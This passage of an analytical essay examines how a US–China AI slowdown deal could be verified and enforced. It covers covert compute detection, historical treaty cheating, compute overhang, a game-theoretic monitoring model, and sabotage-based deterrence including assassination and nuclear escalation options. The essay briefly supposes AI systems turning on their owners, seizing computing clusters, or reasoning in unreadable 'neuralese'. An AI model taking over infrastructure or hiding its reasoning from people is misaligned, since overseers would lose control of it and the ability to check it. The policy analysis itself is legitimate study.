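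Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably detect sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Based on figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts, as much as a small city. Performance per watt has been improving about 1.6-fold a year, so chips five years newer than the H100 would need roughly a tenth as much power for the same computing performance. That is about 60 megawatts, still well above the satellite threshold if the chips are all at one site. Smaller sites are harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

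Electricity records can reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s, about the number needed to perform 10^27 operations in two years, draw 32 megawatts around the clock. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use that much, and they are in well-documented industries such as oil refining and steel, so an unexplained load of this size would stand out. Even 16 H100s use as much electricity as about 20 American households.

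Utilities have already found loads that small. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The local utility, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But BC Hydro was searching its own network and wanted to find the thieves. China's largest utilities belong to the state, so American inspectors would rely on records from the government they were checking.

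That makes people an important source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors as ways to learn about secret data centres. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. This monitoring doesn't need the other side's cooperation, and the United States could start on it before reaching a deal.

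### What smuggling reveals about today's records

Chip smuggling shows how well governments can currently track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so every smuggled chip left the official records somewhere between the factory and its user. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The width of that range also suggests that tracking is poor, since analysts who specialize in the subject couldn't estimate the number to within a factor of ten.

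A 2026 criminal case suggests how large a single operation could be. In March, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, and that many of them went on to China. At $40,000 per H100, the price Astral Codex Ten gives, $2.5 billion would buy at most about 60,000 chips, or 12% of the stockpile the AI Futures Project assumes.

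American records of chips have been weakest after the first sale. In January 2026, the Trump administration adopted rules meant to extend those records, as part of its policy of selling certain chips to China. Astral Codex Ten reports that chipmakers now have to check their customers' identities much as a bank would, show that those customers check their own customers, and certify that the chips are physically secure. Plan A goes further by requiring government permission for every resale and sending inspectors to the data centres.

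The smuggling figures show that Washington would begin the first search with incomplete records, even of chips designed by American companies. But they aren't a direct measure of the odds of a covert project, because smugglers are private traders working against the US government, while a cheating state could set aside chips it had bought or made legally.

### What are the odds?

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project succeeds in its scenario at "less than 10%", because the covert project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. The group considers detection of a project this size very likely, but its replies to readers don't include a separate figure for it. A participant in the online discussion, who argued for a stricter plan that would dismantle the chip industry, thought espionage alone would have more than a 70% chance of finding such a project.

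If a ten-year project has a 70% chance of being discovered, and the risk is the same every year, the chance of discovery is about 11% a year. A project that needed only three years would then have a 70% chance of staying secret. Leaked algorithms would speed up a cheat's research, which would also give spies less time to find the project.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the parties are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because of new technology such as reliable lie detectors. Inspectors could use these to question the officials who would know. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of such lie detectors at only about two in three, even in a world where AI has matched the top human experts. The confidence is easier to justify if it comes mostly from chip records and ordinary intelligence work.

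Some readers think a covert project would be worth attempting even with a small chance of success. One argued that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the deal would slow America down. But China would get the same benefit by complying, so this is a reason to sign and not much of a reason to cheat. Cheating adds a small chance of victory and a larger chance of discovery, which could end the slowdown and bring retaliation.

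A government that expected the deal to fail might also start a covert project to get a head start. The scenario puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50%, far higher than the chance that a covert project succeeds. The government's hidden chips would add almost nothing to the tens of millions it could openly use again once the deal ended, but years of secret research might be useful. This seems a more plausible motive than a plan to win outright, and it would tempt both sides.

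The participant who favoured dismantling the chip industry argued that even after building a superintelligence in secret, a country would probably still need robots, factories and many more chips before it could defeat anyone, and that other countries would notice it building them. The same participant thought a cheater would have an easier path under Plan A than in a world with few chips, because its new AI could try to take over the huge computing clusters and robot economy that the plan allows.

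### The Soviet biological weapons programme

States can sometimes keep large weapons programmes secret for years, even after signing a treaty that bans them. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. Within about two years, it had set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the wider programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

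The convention provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. According to Alibek, many Soviet scientists believed that the United States was cheating, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Without inspections, the Soviet Union had no good way to confirm that the programme had ended.

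In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and said so in 1980, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The argument lasted until after the Soviet Union collapsed, when a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

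Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet Biopreparat biological weapons programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989, about 15 years after the programme began. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and their experts visited several sites in January 1991, but the Soviet government continued to deny the programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

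Fifteen years is longer than the covert project described by the AI Futures Project would need. The case also shows that a secret shared by thousands of people does not always leak quickly. Most of those people lived in a closed society where talking was extremely dangerous, and many knew only their own part of the work. China today is more open than the Soviet Union was, and its AI researchers have many foreign contacts, but a government could staff a secret laboratory with people who have few such contacts.

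### Undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and Iran

Iraq deceived inspectors who were already in the country. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most countries from building nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha to confirm that Iraq still had the nuclear material it had declared. During the 1980s, Iraq ran a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

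Foreign intelligence agencies knew that Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb but badly underestimated its progress. One of the methods Iraq used to enrich uranium relied on calutrons, giant electromagnetic machines that the United States had given up after the Second World War and few analysts expected to see again. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Helped by information from a defector, they found the calutrons within about three months, and by September they had documents describing work on the weapon itself.

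The difference lay mainly in the inspectors' powers. For years, they had checked declared material competently but missed the undeclared programme nearby. In 1997, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples in countries that accept it. An AI treaty that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake of leaving undeclared sites unchecked.

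In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed another, built into a mountain at Fordow. Western intelligence agencies were watching Fordow before it was finished. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors also monitored Iran's uranium mines and its production of centrifuge parts, so Iran would have needed a secret version of the whole supply chain to build a bomb undetected.

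### Where the comparison with chips holds

Advanced chips are more like nuclear material than germs, because they have a supply chain that inspectors can easily follow. Tracking every new chip would be much like monitoring Iran's centrifuge parts. A biological weapons laboratory has no such supply chain, since it can grow its dangerous ingredients from a tiny sample with equipment that vaccine makers also use.

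The comparison with uranium is weaker for chips that already exist. Enriching uranium tends to leave particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip leaves no such trace in a building after its owner removes it. However, chips wear out, while enriched uranium lasts almost indefinitely, so a country with hidden chips has to use them while they still work, which takes electricity.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs built under current conditions would more likely than not turn on their owners, another difference from nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to pose this danger. A covert project would have to make its AI safe in secret, with a small staff and few outsiders to notice mistakes. Leaders who believed their AI would probably turn on them would have less reason to cheat than Iraq's or the Soviet Union's leaders did. But the risk wouldn't deter a government that didn't believe in it,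 and that government's project would be more dangerous.

Nuclear inspectors also have a fairly stable target. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it can plan inspections around that amount for decades. Chips have no such lasting threshold, so a stockpile too small to worry about in 2030 might be a concern by 2038, even if no chips were added.

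## Why a pause gets harder to keep as compute grows

Even chips that both governments know about can make a pause harder to keep. Plan A holds back improvements in AI software but lets companies keep building data centres through most of the 2030s. Even if inspectors found no violations, the hardware a country could race with if it left the deal would grow each year. Researchers call this an overhang, meaning compute or known methods that build up unused during a pause and would speed up progress if it ended. An overhang makes a breakout (a party's move to resume forbidden development) quicker and more tempting, and leaves everyone else less time to respond.

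### The dry tinder argument

Tom Davidson, who had commented on a draft of Plan A, described the problem in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then, to study the fire, puts up huge buildings that burn easily.

In the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's stock of compute grows fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year from 2030, making it roughly 100 times larger by the start of 2033. After one more year at that rate and six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, it is nearly 100 times larger again by 2040. Davidson combines these figures with the group's estimate that each tenfold rise in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster in August 2026.

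| When the deal ends | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of a one-year explosion at Davidson's rate | Length at Kokotajlo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4½ days |

Compute may not grow that fast. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time for building more compute, so the first hundredfold increase would take about two years longer. This would only postpone the problem, since a hundredfold increase is just as dangerous in 2035 as in 2033.

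A more serious weakness of the 14-hour figure is that some experiments can't be shortened. If these take up one week of the original year, no amount of compute can make the explosion take less than a week. The two-week figure for 2033 is therefore much easier to believe than the 14-hour figure for 2040. Either timeline would leave a rival government very little time to confirm what was happening and decide what to do.

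The more a rise in compute speeds up research, the more dangerous a large declared stockpile becomes compared with a small hidden one. If a tenfold rise in compute speeds up research fivefold, a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's chips works about 11 times more slowly than the laboratory. This fits the AI Futures Project's claim that a covert project would need more than ten years to do a year's work. At Kokotajlo's threefold rate, the overhang is less alarming, but the covert project would need only about five years to do the same work.

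### Forbidden methods and more projects

Unused algorithms build up as well. The Consortium, through which Plan A's member countries run the deal, decides which of the algorithms that companies publish are too dangerous to use, but the forbidden ones remain public. A country that breaks out can therefore start using several years' worth of them almost at once. If they made training ten times more efficient, the country could train as if it had ten times as many chips. Davidson doesn't estimate how large this stock would be. Some of the methods might fail at first, since nobody would have tried them on the largest models.

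The number of projects able to break out also rises. Plan A spreads compute and algorithms among many companies and countries so that none can monopolise AI. If each capable project had a 1% chance of breaking out in any year, the chance that at least one did so within a decade would be 18% with two projects and 63% with ten. A government that expects somebody else to break out has a reason to go first, particularly if the winner could have superintelligence within a week or two.

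### Could the pause make things worse?

Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A and thinks that whether it is worth the risk depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. For someone who is 99% sure that the present path ends in extinction, a faster explosion later can't add much risk. But if someone puts the risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion, a plan that multiplies the world's compute and then collapses could be far worse than no plan.

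The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down before 2040. If we assume, generously, that there is no risk if the deal holds, and that every breakdown leads to a race, then the plan reduces total risk only if a race after the breakdown is less than twice as dangerous as a race today. For someone who puts today's risk at 10%, a breakdown that raised it to 20% would cancel the whole benefit. For someone who puts today's risk above 50%, a breakdown couldn't cancel the benefit, because the risk can't double without exceeding 100%.

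But a faster race later would not necessarily be more dangerous. Researchers would start it with several more years of alignment work behind them, which might matter more than the speed. Countries could also choose to go more slowly than their hardware allowed, though frightened rivals might not. Davidson's argument is strongest if the extra years produce little useful safety research, but the pause would also have been least valuable in that case.

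The AI Futures Project's main reply, as thezvi notes, is to let each side destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo told Lawfare this was a fail-safe that would return the world to roughly the compute it had when the deal began. He said Plan A could go ahead without it, but with more risk.

### Gan's agreement game

Davidson's argument gives no date at which a pause would become unstable. Gan calculates one by adding an agreement to the model of a leader and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop capability research when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering, but continue safety research. They have good reason to want a long pause, because in the takeoff model a mutual 24-month pause reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the second country also finishes, the pause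 reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

The game covers one round of decisions, at a date when the parties review the agreement:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*. This is the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a secret programme if there were one.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
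4. If only one advances and inspectors find out in time, the other decides whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving. Full strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

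| What happens | Payoff before paying for monitoring |
|---|---|
| A country advances and its rival never responds | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, a pause is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring can change the outcome because a country that catches its rival breaking the pause gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its own development and only 0.6 by waiting, so the rival should expect it to restart.

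The participation bound is the most monitoring that both countries will accept. Mutual restraint gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, and monitoring at a rate of *m* findings a month lowers that payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month.

The deterrence bound is the least monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable. It depends on the response window, *w*, which is how many months the other side has to act before the cheat's gain becomes decisive. Inspectors find the programme in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat gets 1.0 if they do and 3.2 if they don't, while an honest country gets 2.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

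*mw* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Both bounds can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

This standard of deterrence is weak because it requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. The agreement deters a government that weighs the average result, but gives little protection against one that is desperate or likes to gamble.

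### Why the window closes

In the main example, the follower's response window is the time a secret programme would need to overtake the paused leader. The visible gap in capability stays the same throughout the pause, but compute doubles every six months. A programme that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it |
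|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring to deter the other from cheating. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but neither government would think them worth paying for. A fixed standard for inspection also becomes inadequate, because inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would find it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

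If the countries also agree to do the same safety research and verify it, the limit moves to month 25.5. Gan calculates that the follower's extra work makes a 36-month pause about a third safer, and applies the same reduction to the game's 10% risk. Restraint becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will do more to prevent it. A window of 5.44 months is then enough.

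Cheaper monitoring helps more. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and the necessary window falls to 3.45 months. Gan gives month 31.8 as the last date in this case, but only because the example assumes a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice the original amount, no agreement is possible even at the start.

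Slow responses also shorten the window. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after a warning, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If it needs two months, the last date is month 10.9.

### Less time between near-equals

A follower that relies less on learning from the leader catches up sooner. If that learning supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the last date at which the agreement can be supported moves earlier, to month 2.5. A follower that starts six months behind, with the leader's full research capacity but nothing to learn from the leader, catches up in 4.4 months. In that case, the agreement can't start at all unless monitoring costs less.

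When the two countries are exactly equal, one that cheats takes the lead on the first day, so how long an agreement lasts depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is six months of full-speed progress, no agreement works at the baseline cost. If it is 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it is the whole 18-month takeoff, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

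Plan A would narrow the gap between the United States and China in both compute and knowledge. In Davidson's figures for the scenario, the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China 8% before the deal, but 35% and 20% in 2040, so China goes from a tenth of American compute to more than half. By Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, a country with that much compute would have to be about eight months behind for an agreement to start at the baseline cost. Published algorithms would also narrow the gap in knowledge. Spreading power more evenly may make China willing to sign, but it would also give each side less time to respond to a breakout.

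Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If the leader expected 55% of control after a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from restraint, and the last date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Some assumptions matter little. Doubling the length of the takeoff to 36 months, for example, moves the last date only to month 19.1. The values that governments are assumed to place on survival and control matter much more, and Gan acknowledges that these are not based on evidence.

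The game's risks of catastrophe are also much milder than those in the takeoff model. Under the takeoff model's figures, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing too, and since the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of retaliation believable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carries only a 25% risk, the threat is believable from the beginning, but restraint is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. Governments therefore have to fear a race enough to pay for monitoring while still being willing to retaliate if a rival cheats.

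The main example also assumes that being overtaken is a decisive loss. But even if the leader ignored a breakout for the full 36 months, it would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower would therefore have a reason to break out only if it could use its temporary lead before then, perhaps for cyberattacks or new weapons.

Finally, the game has a single round in which every finding is public and true. Real governments could renew the agreement repeatedly, which would give them more reason to keep it, but false alarms would make it harder to keep.

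### Comparing the dates with Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040, which is about three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. Even the longest time, 31.8 months, is only a little more than half of those five years. According to the same equations, if the scheduled pause were longer, monitoring at half the cost would support the agreement until about month 37. For the agreement to last the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original amount.

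However, Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, and under Plan A it would grow much more slowly by then. The AI Futures Project's figure for 2034 to 2040 is 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. In the middle of that range, compute doubles every 18 months instead of every six. By a rough calculation with Gan's equations, the limit is then four to five years for a leader and follower, but only about 31 months for two equal countries that need a 12-month lead to win.

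These figures can't show whether Plan A's pause would last. The pause in Gan's example also starts much earlier, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's starts when AI matches top human experts. But the figures suggest that compute growth during the pause matters as much as the quality of inspections. Negotiators who wanted a five-year pause would have good reason to write a low limit on new chips into the agreement.

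### Freezing hardware and advancing through software

Davidson would go further and ban new data centres and chip factories from the start. Companies would still improve AI, but slowly and through better software. The hardware overhang would stop growing, and a country that broke out of the agreement in 2036 would have roughly the chips it had in 2030.

The main drawback of fixing compute is that it could make AI harder to align. With plenty of compute, developers can make AI more capable by running very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can read. If compute were fixed, they would have to get more from smaller models, and might turn to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. Davidson agrees that the large models are probably safer and calls this "a big deal". But he thinks developers will have to learn to align neuralese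 systems eventually, and could do so with help from the more readable AI they already have.

Leaks are another drawback, because progress would come mainly from better algorithms, which a covert project can copy. Hidden chips would also matter more. The AI Futures Project's hypothetical stockpile would stay near 0.25% of the world's chips if nobody built more, but would fall to 0.0025% if legal compute grew a hundredfold. Davidson suggests tighter security, the same preference for very large-scale methods as in Plan A, and software designed to run badly on any hardware except the legal projects' own.

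Readers of the Forethought post raised two further problems. Software is less predictable, because somebody might invent an AI that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning as it works. Governments can also regulate a large quantity of chips fairly easily, but would have to argue about which research to allow. Plan A favours hardware partly because it is so hard to stop algorithms from spreading. Davidson isn't sure which route is safer, and his impression is that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

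The AI Futures Project's own estimates somewhat support Davidson's preference. It estimates that a breakdown of the deal is about five times as likely as a successful covert project, so protection against a breakdown may be worth some extra risk from hidden chips. But those estimates are for Plan A, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a hardware freeze, which would make a covert project more likely to succeed.

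Davidson's final argument is that the world should start with software because that choice would be easier to reverse. If neuralese proved too hard to align, governments could allow new data centres again. If they started with hardware and then found that they couldn't detect a breakout in time, they would have to demolish some of the most valuable buildings in the world. This is persuasive about chips, but starting with software could be irreversible too. Once a dangerous algorithm has leaked, governments can't make everyone forget it, whereas they can still demolish a data centre, however unpopular that would be.

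## Threats to destroy a rival's computing power

Besides demolishing its own data centres, a government can threaten to destroy its rival's. Such a threat might replace an agreement if each country expected to lose its hardware by racing to superintelligence. It might also enforce an agreement if each party built its data centres where the other could destroy them. Researchers have developed a version of each idea, both named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither of two countries will attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

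### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed the first version of this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a country with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons that defeat every other country, and might even neutralise the others' nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't do this, so they would rather wreck the project than wait. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first.

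The main trigger is what the three call an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. The response starts small and gets worse if the rival carries on. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the steps as follows in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, using both the original paper and his own ideas:

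- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- sabotage that is hard to trace, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets
- nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the country

The lower steps give the rival a chance to stop before anyone fires a missile. To keep the process under control, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what the centres are used for.

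*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the world is already approaching this situation, whether or not anybody adopts it as a policy. It points out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival technology and that military hackers prepare attacks on it. Frontier AI is also an easy target. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground, and security at most laboratories is lax.

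Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%.

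MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives David Abecassis's own views and not the institute's, asks why governments weren't already using threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. Secrecy could explain why nobody has heard of any sabotage, but it explains the lack of threats less well, because a threat deters only a government that knows about it. A simpler explanation is that governments don't yet believe superintelligence is close enough to fight over.

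### Drawing a line that spies can see

A country can deter an action only if it can tell when its rival has taken it. A nuclear attack is fairly easy to recognize, but AI companies automate their research a little at a time. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives this as one reason for doubting the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government that wanted to avoid provoking its rival could let its AI companies continue in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

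Abecassis adds that dangerous skills develop alongside ordinary ones. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at designing AI, and its developers can improve it further after training, in ways that even they can't fully predict. A foreign spy agency would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs a believable threat to get inspections and can't tell when to carry out the threat without them.

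Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never said how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a small act of sabotage can show where it is. This is a fair answer about vagueness, but a cyberattack that blacks out a country is obvious once it has happened, and automated research inside a guarded building may not be.

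Jason Ross Arnold discusses that problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no visible trace. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it surprised senior American officials who had been watching China's AI industry for years. A government can also mistake a harmless project for a threat. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that China is racing to build superintelligence.

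False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival has secretly automated its AI research, and that spies notice 90% of real cases but also raise the alarm in 10% of the years when nothing is happening. About two in three alarms would then be false. A president who waited for better evidence might wait too long. But if the rival's leaders knew that the president might not wait, they would have a reason to attack first.

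Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics' objections apply to the race itself, since poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments with or without MAIM. They expect inspections to reduce the danger. They also think an intelligence recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that it would need only days or weeks. But under MAIM, a frightened government might respond to a false alarm by attacking, whereas in an ordinary race it would speed up its own research, which is dangerous but leaves time to discover the mistake.

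### How much delay sabotage can buy

Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project would fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make the rival suffer for trying, even if the project succeeds. MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) begins as denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage can hold a project back enough for this to work. Developers who discover that somebody has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Abecassis also reports that in the limited number of AI war games he has seen, players often have the United States and China sabotage each other, which slows both projects but stops neither.

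Even a very destructive attack may not delay a rival for long if the chip factories survive. Suppose a country's compute quadruples every year, as in Gan's model, and an attacker destroys 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule and the country can find buildings and power for them, it will regain its old total in less than six months. A year after the attack, it will have 3.1 times its original stock instead of four times, which is about two months behind where it would have been without the attack.

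The government could also give all the country's remaining chips to one laboratory. In the AI Futures Project's figures for 2029, the United States has about 160 million H100-equivalents. If 16 million survived, that laboratory would have about as many as a leading company had before the attack. The attack would have replaced several competing projects with a single national one that had a strong reason to hurry.

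Destroying chip factories would cause a longer delay, but mainly if the attacker did it years before superintelligence was due, when the case for attacking would be weakest. Later, the chips already installed might be enough to build it. The defender could also move its research underground or spread training over many small sites. Delaney counters that this would be slow and expensive, and that the defender's rival might catch up in the meantime.

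Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a government has little reason to give in to the threat, because it loses its AI project whether it gives in or is sabotaged. For the threat to make a difference, the attacker has to add some other harm. MAIM then becomes deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war.

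Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The threat would force a determined rival to spend heavily on protection, and might steer it away from the riskiest kinds of research. A rival that continued despite several rounds of sabotage would also reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay the most dangerous development for some years, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify. This aim is much more modest than the permanent stalemate the nuclear comparison suggests, and easier to defend.

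### Plan B and the risk of war

Plan B in *AI 2040*, which an explainer by Timewell sums up as "sabotage China", is the unilateral form of this policy. Under this plan, the United States tries to hold China back by damaging its data centres and chip factories, and moves on to open strikes if quieter methods fail. The AI Futures Project wrote Plan B in much less detail than Plan A, so it gives little evidence about how well the sabotage would work.

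The risk of war depends heavily on what the attacker does with its own AI. Under MAIM, each country accepts limits on its own development and demands the same of its rival. Delaney thinks a victim would be much more willing to settle with an attacker that was also slowing down. If the attacker races ahead, as in Plan B, the victim can't end the contest by stopping, because it would fall further behind. Plan B is therefore more likely than MAIM to end in war, even if the first attacks are identical.

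In September 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS published a report suggesting that the United States consider military strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Its author, named as Stokes in a news report reproduced in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*, wrote that officials would have to weigh the risk of starting a wider war with China. William Hartung, who studies weapons policy at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, called the idea "the height of recklessness" because it would mean attacking buildings for what China might do with them later.

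Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But no nuclear-armed country has bombed another's data centres, and nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major wars with each other. A missile that hit a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would probably also hit computers used by hospitals, banks or the armed forces, and the victim might see it as the start of a wider attack. Delaney thinks China would be more willing to strike if it were already fighting the United States over Taiwan, in which case AI would make an existing war worse.

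Quieter sabotage carries less risk of immediate war but is harder to deter. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. A country can protect its sites so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something, such as access to the technology, that makes peace more attractive. Retaliation is difficult after a cyberattack or an assassination if nobody can prove who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja don't see this as a problem for MAIM, because fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur stays anonymous. But anonymity still endangers peace, because a government that can't identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country.

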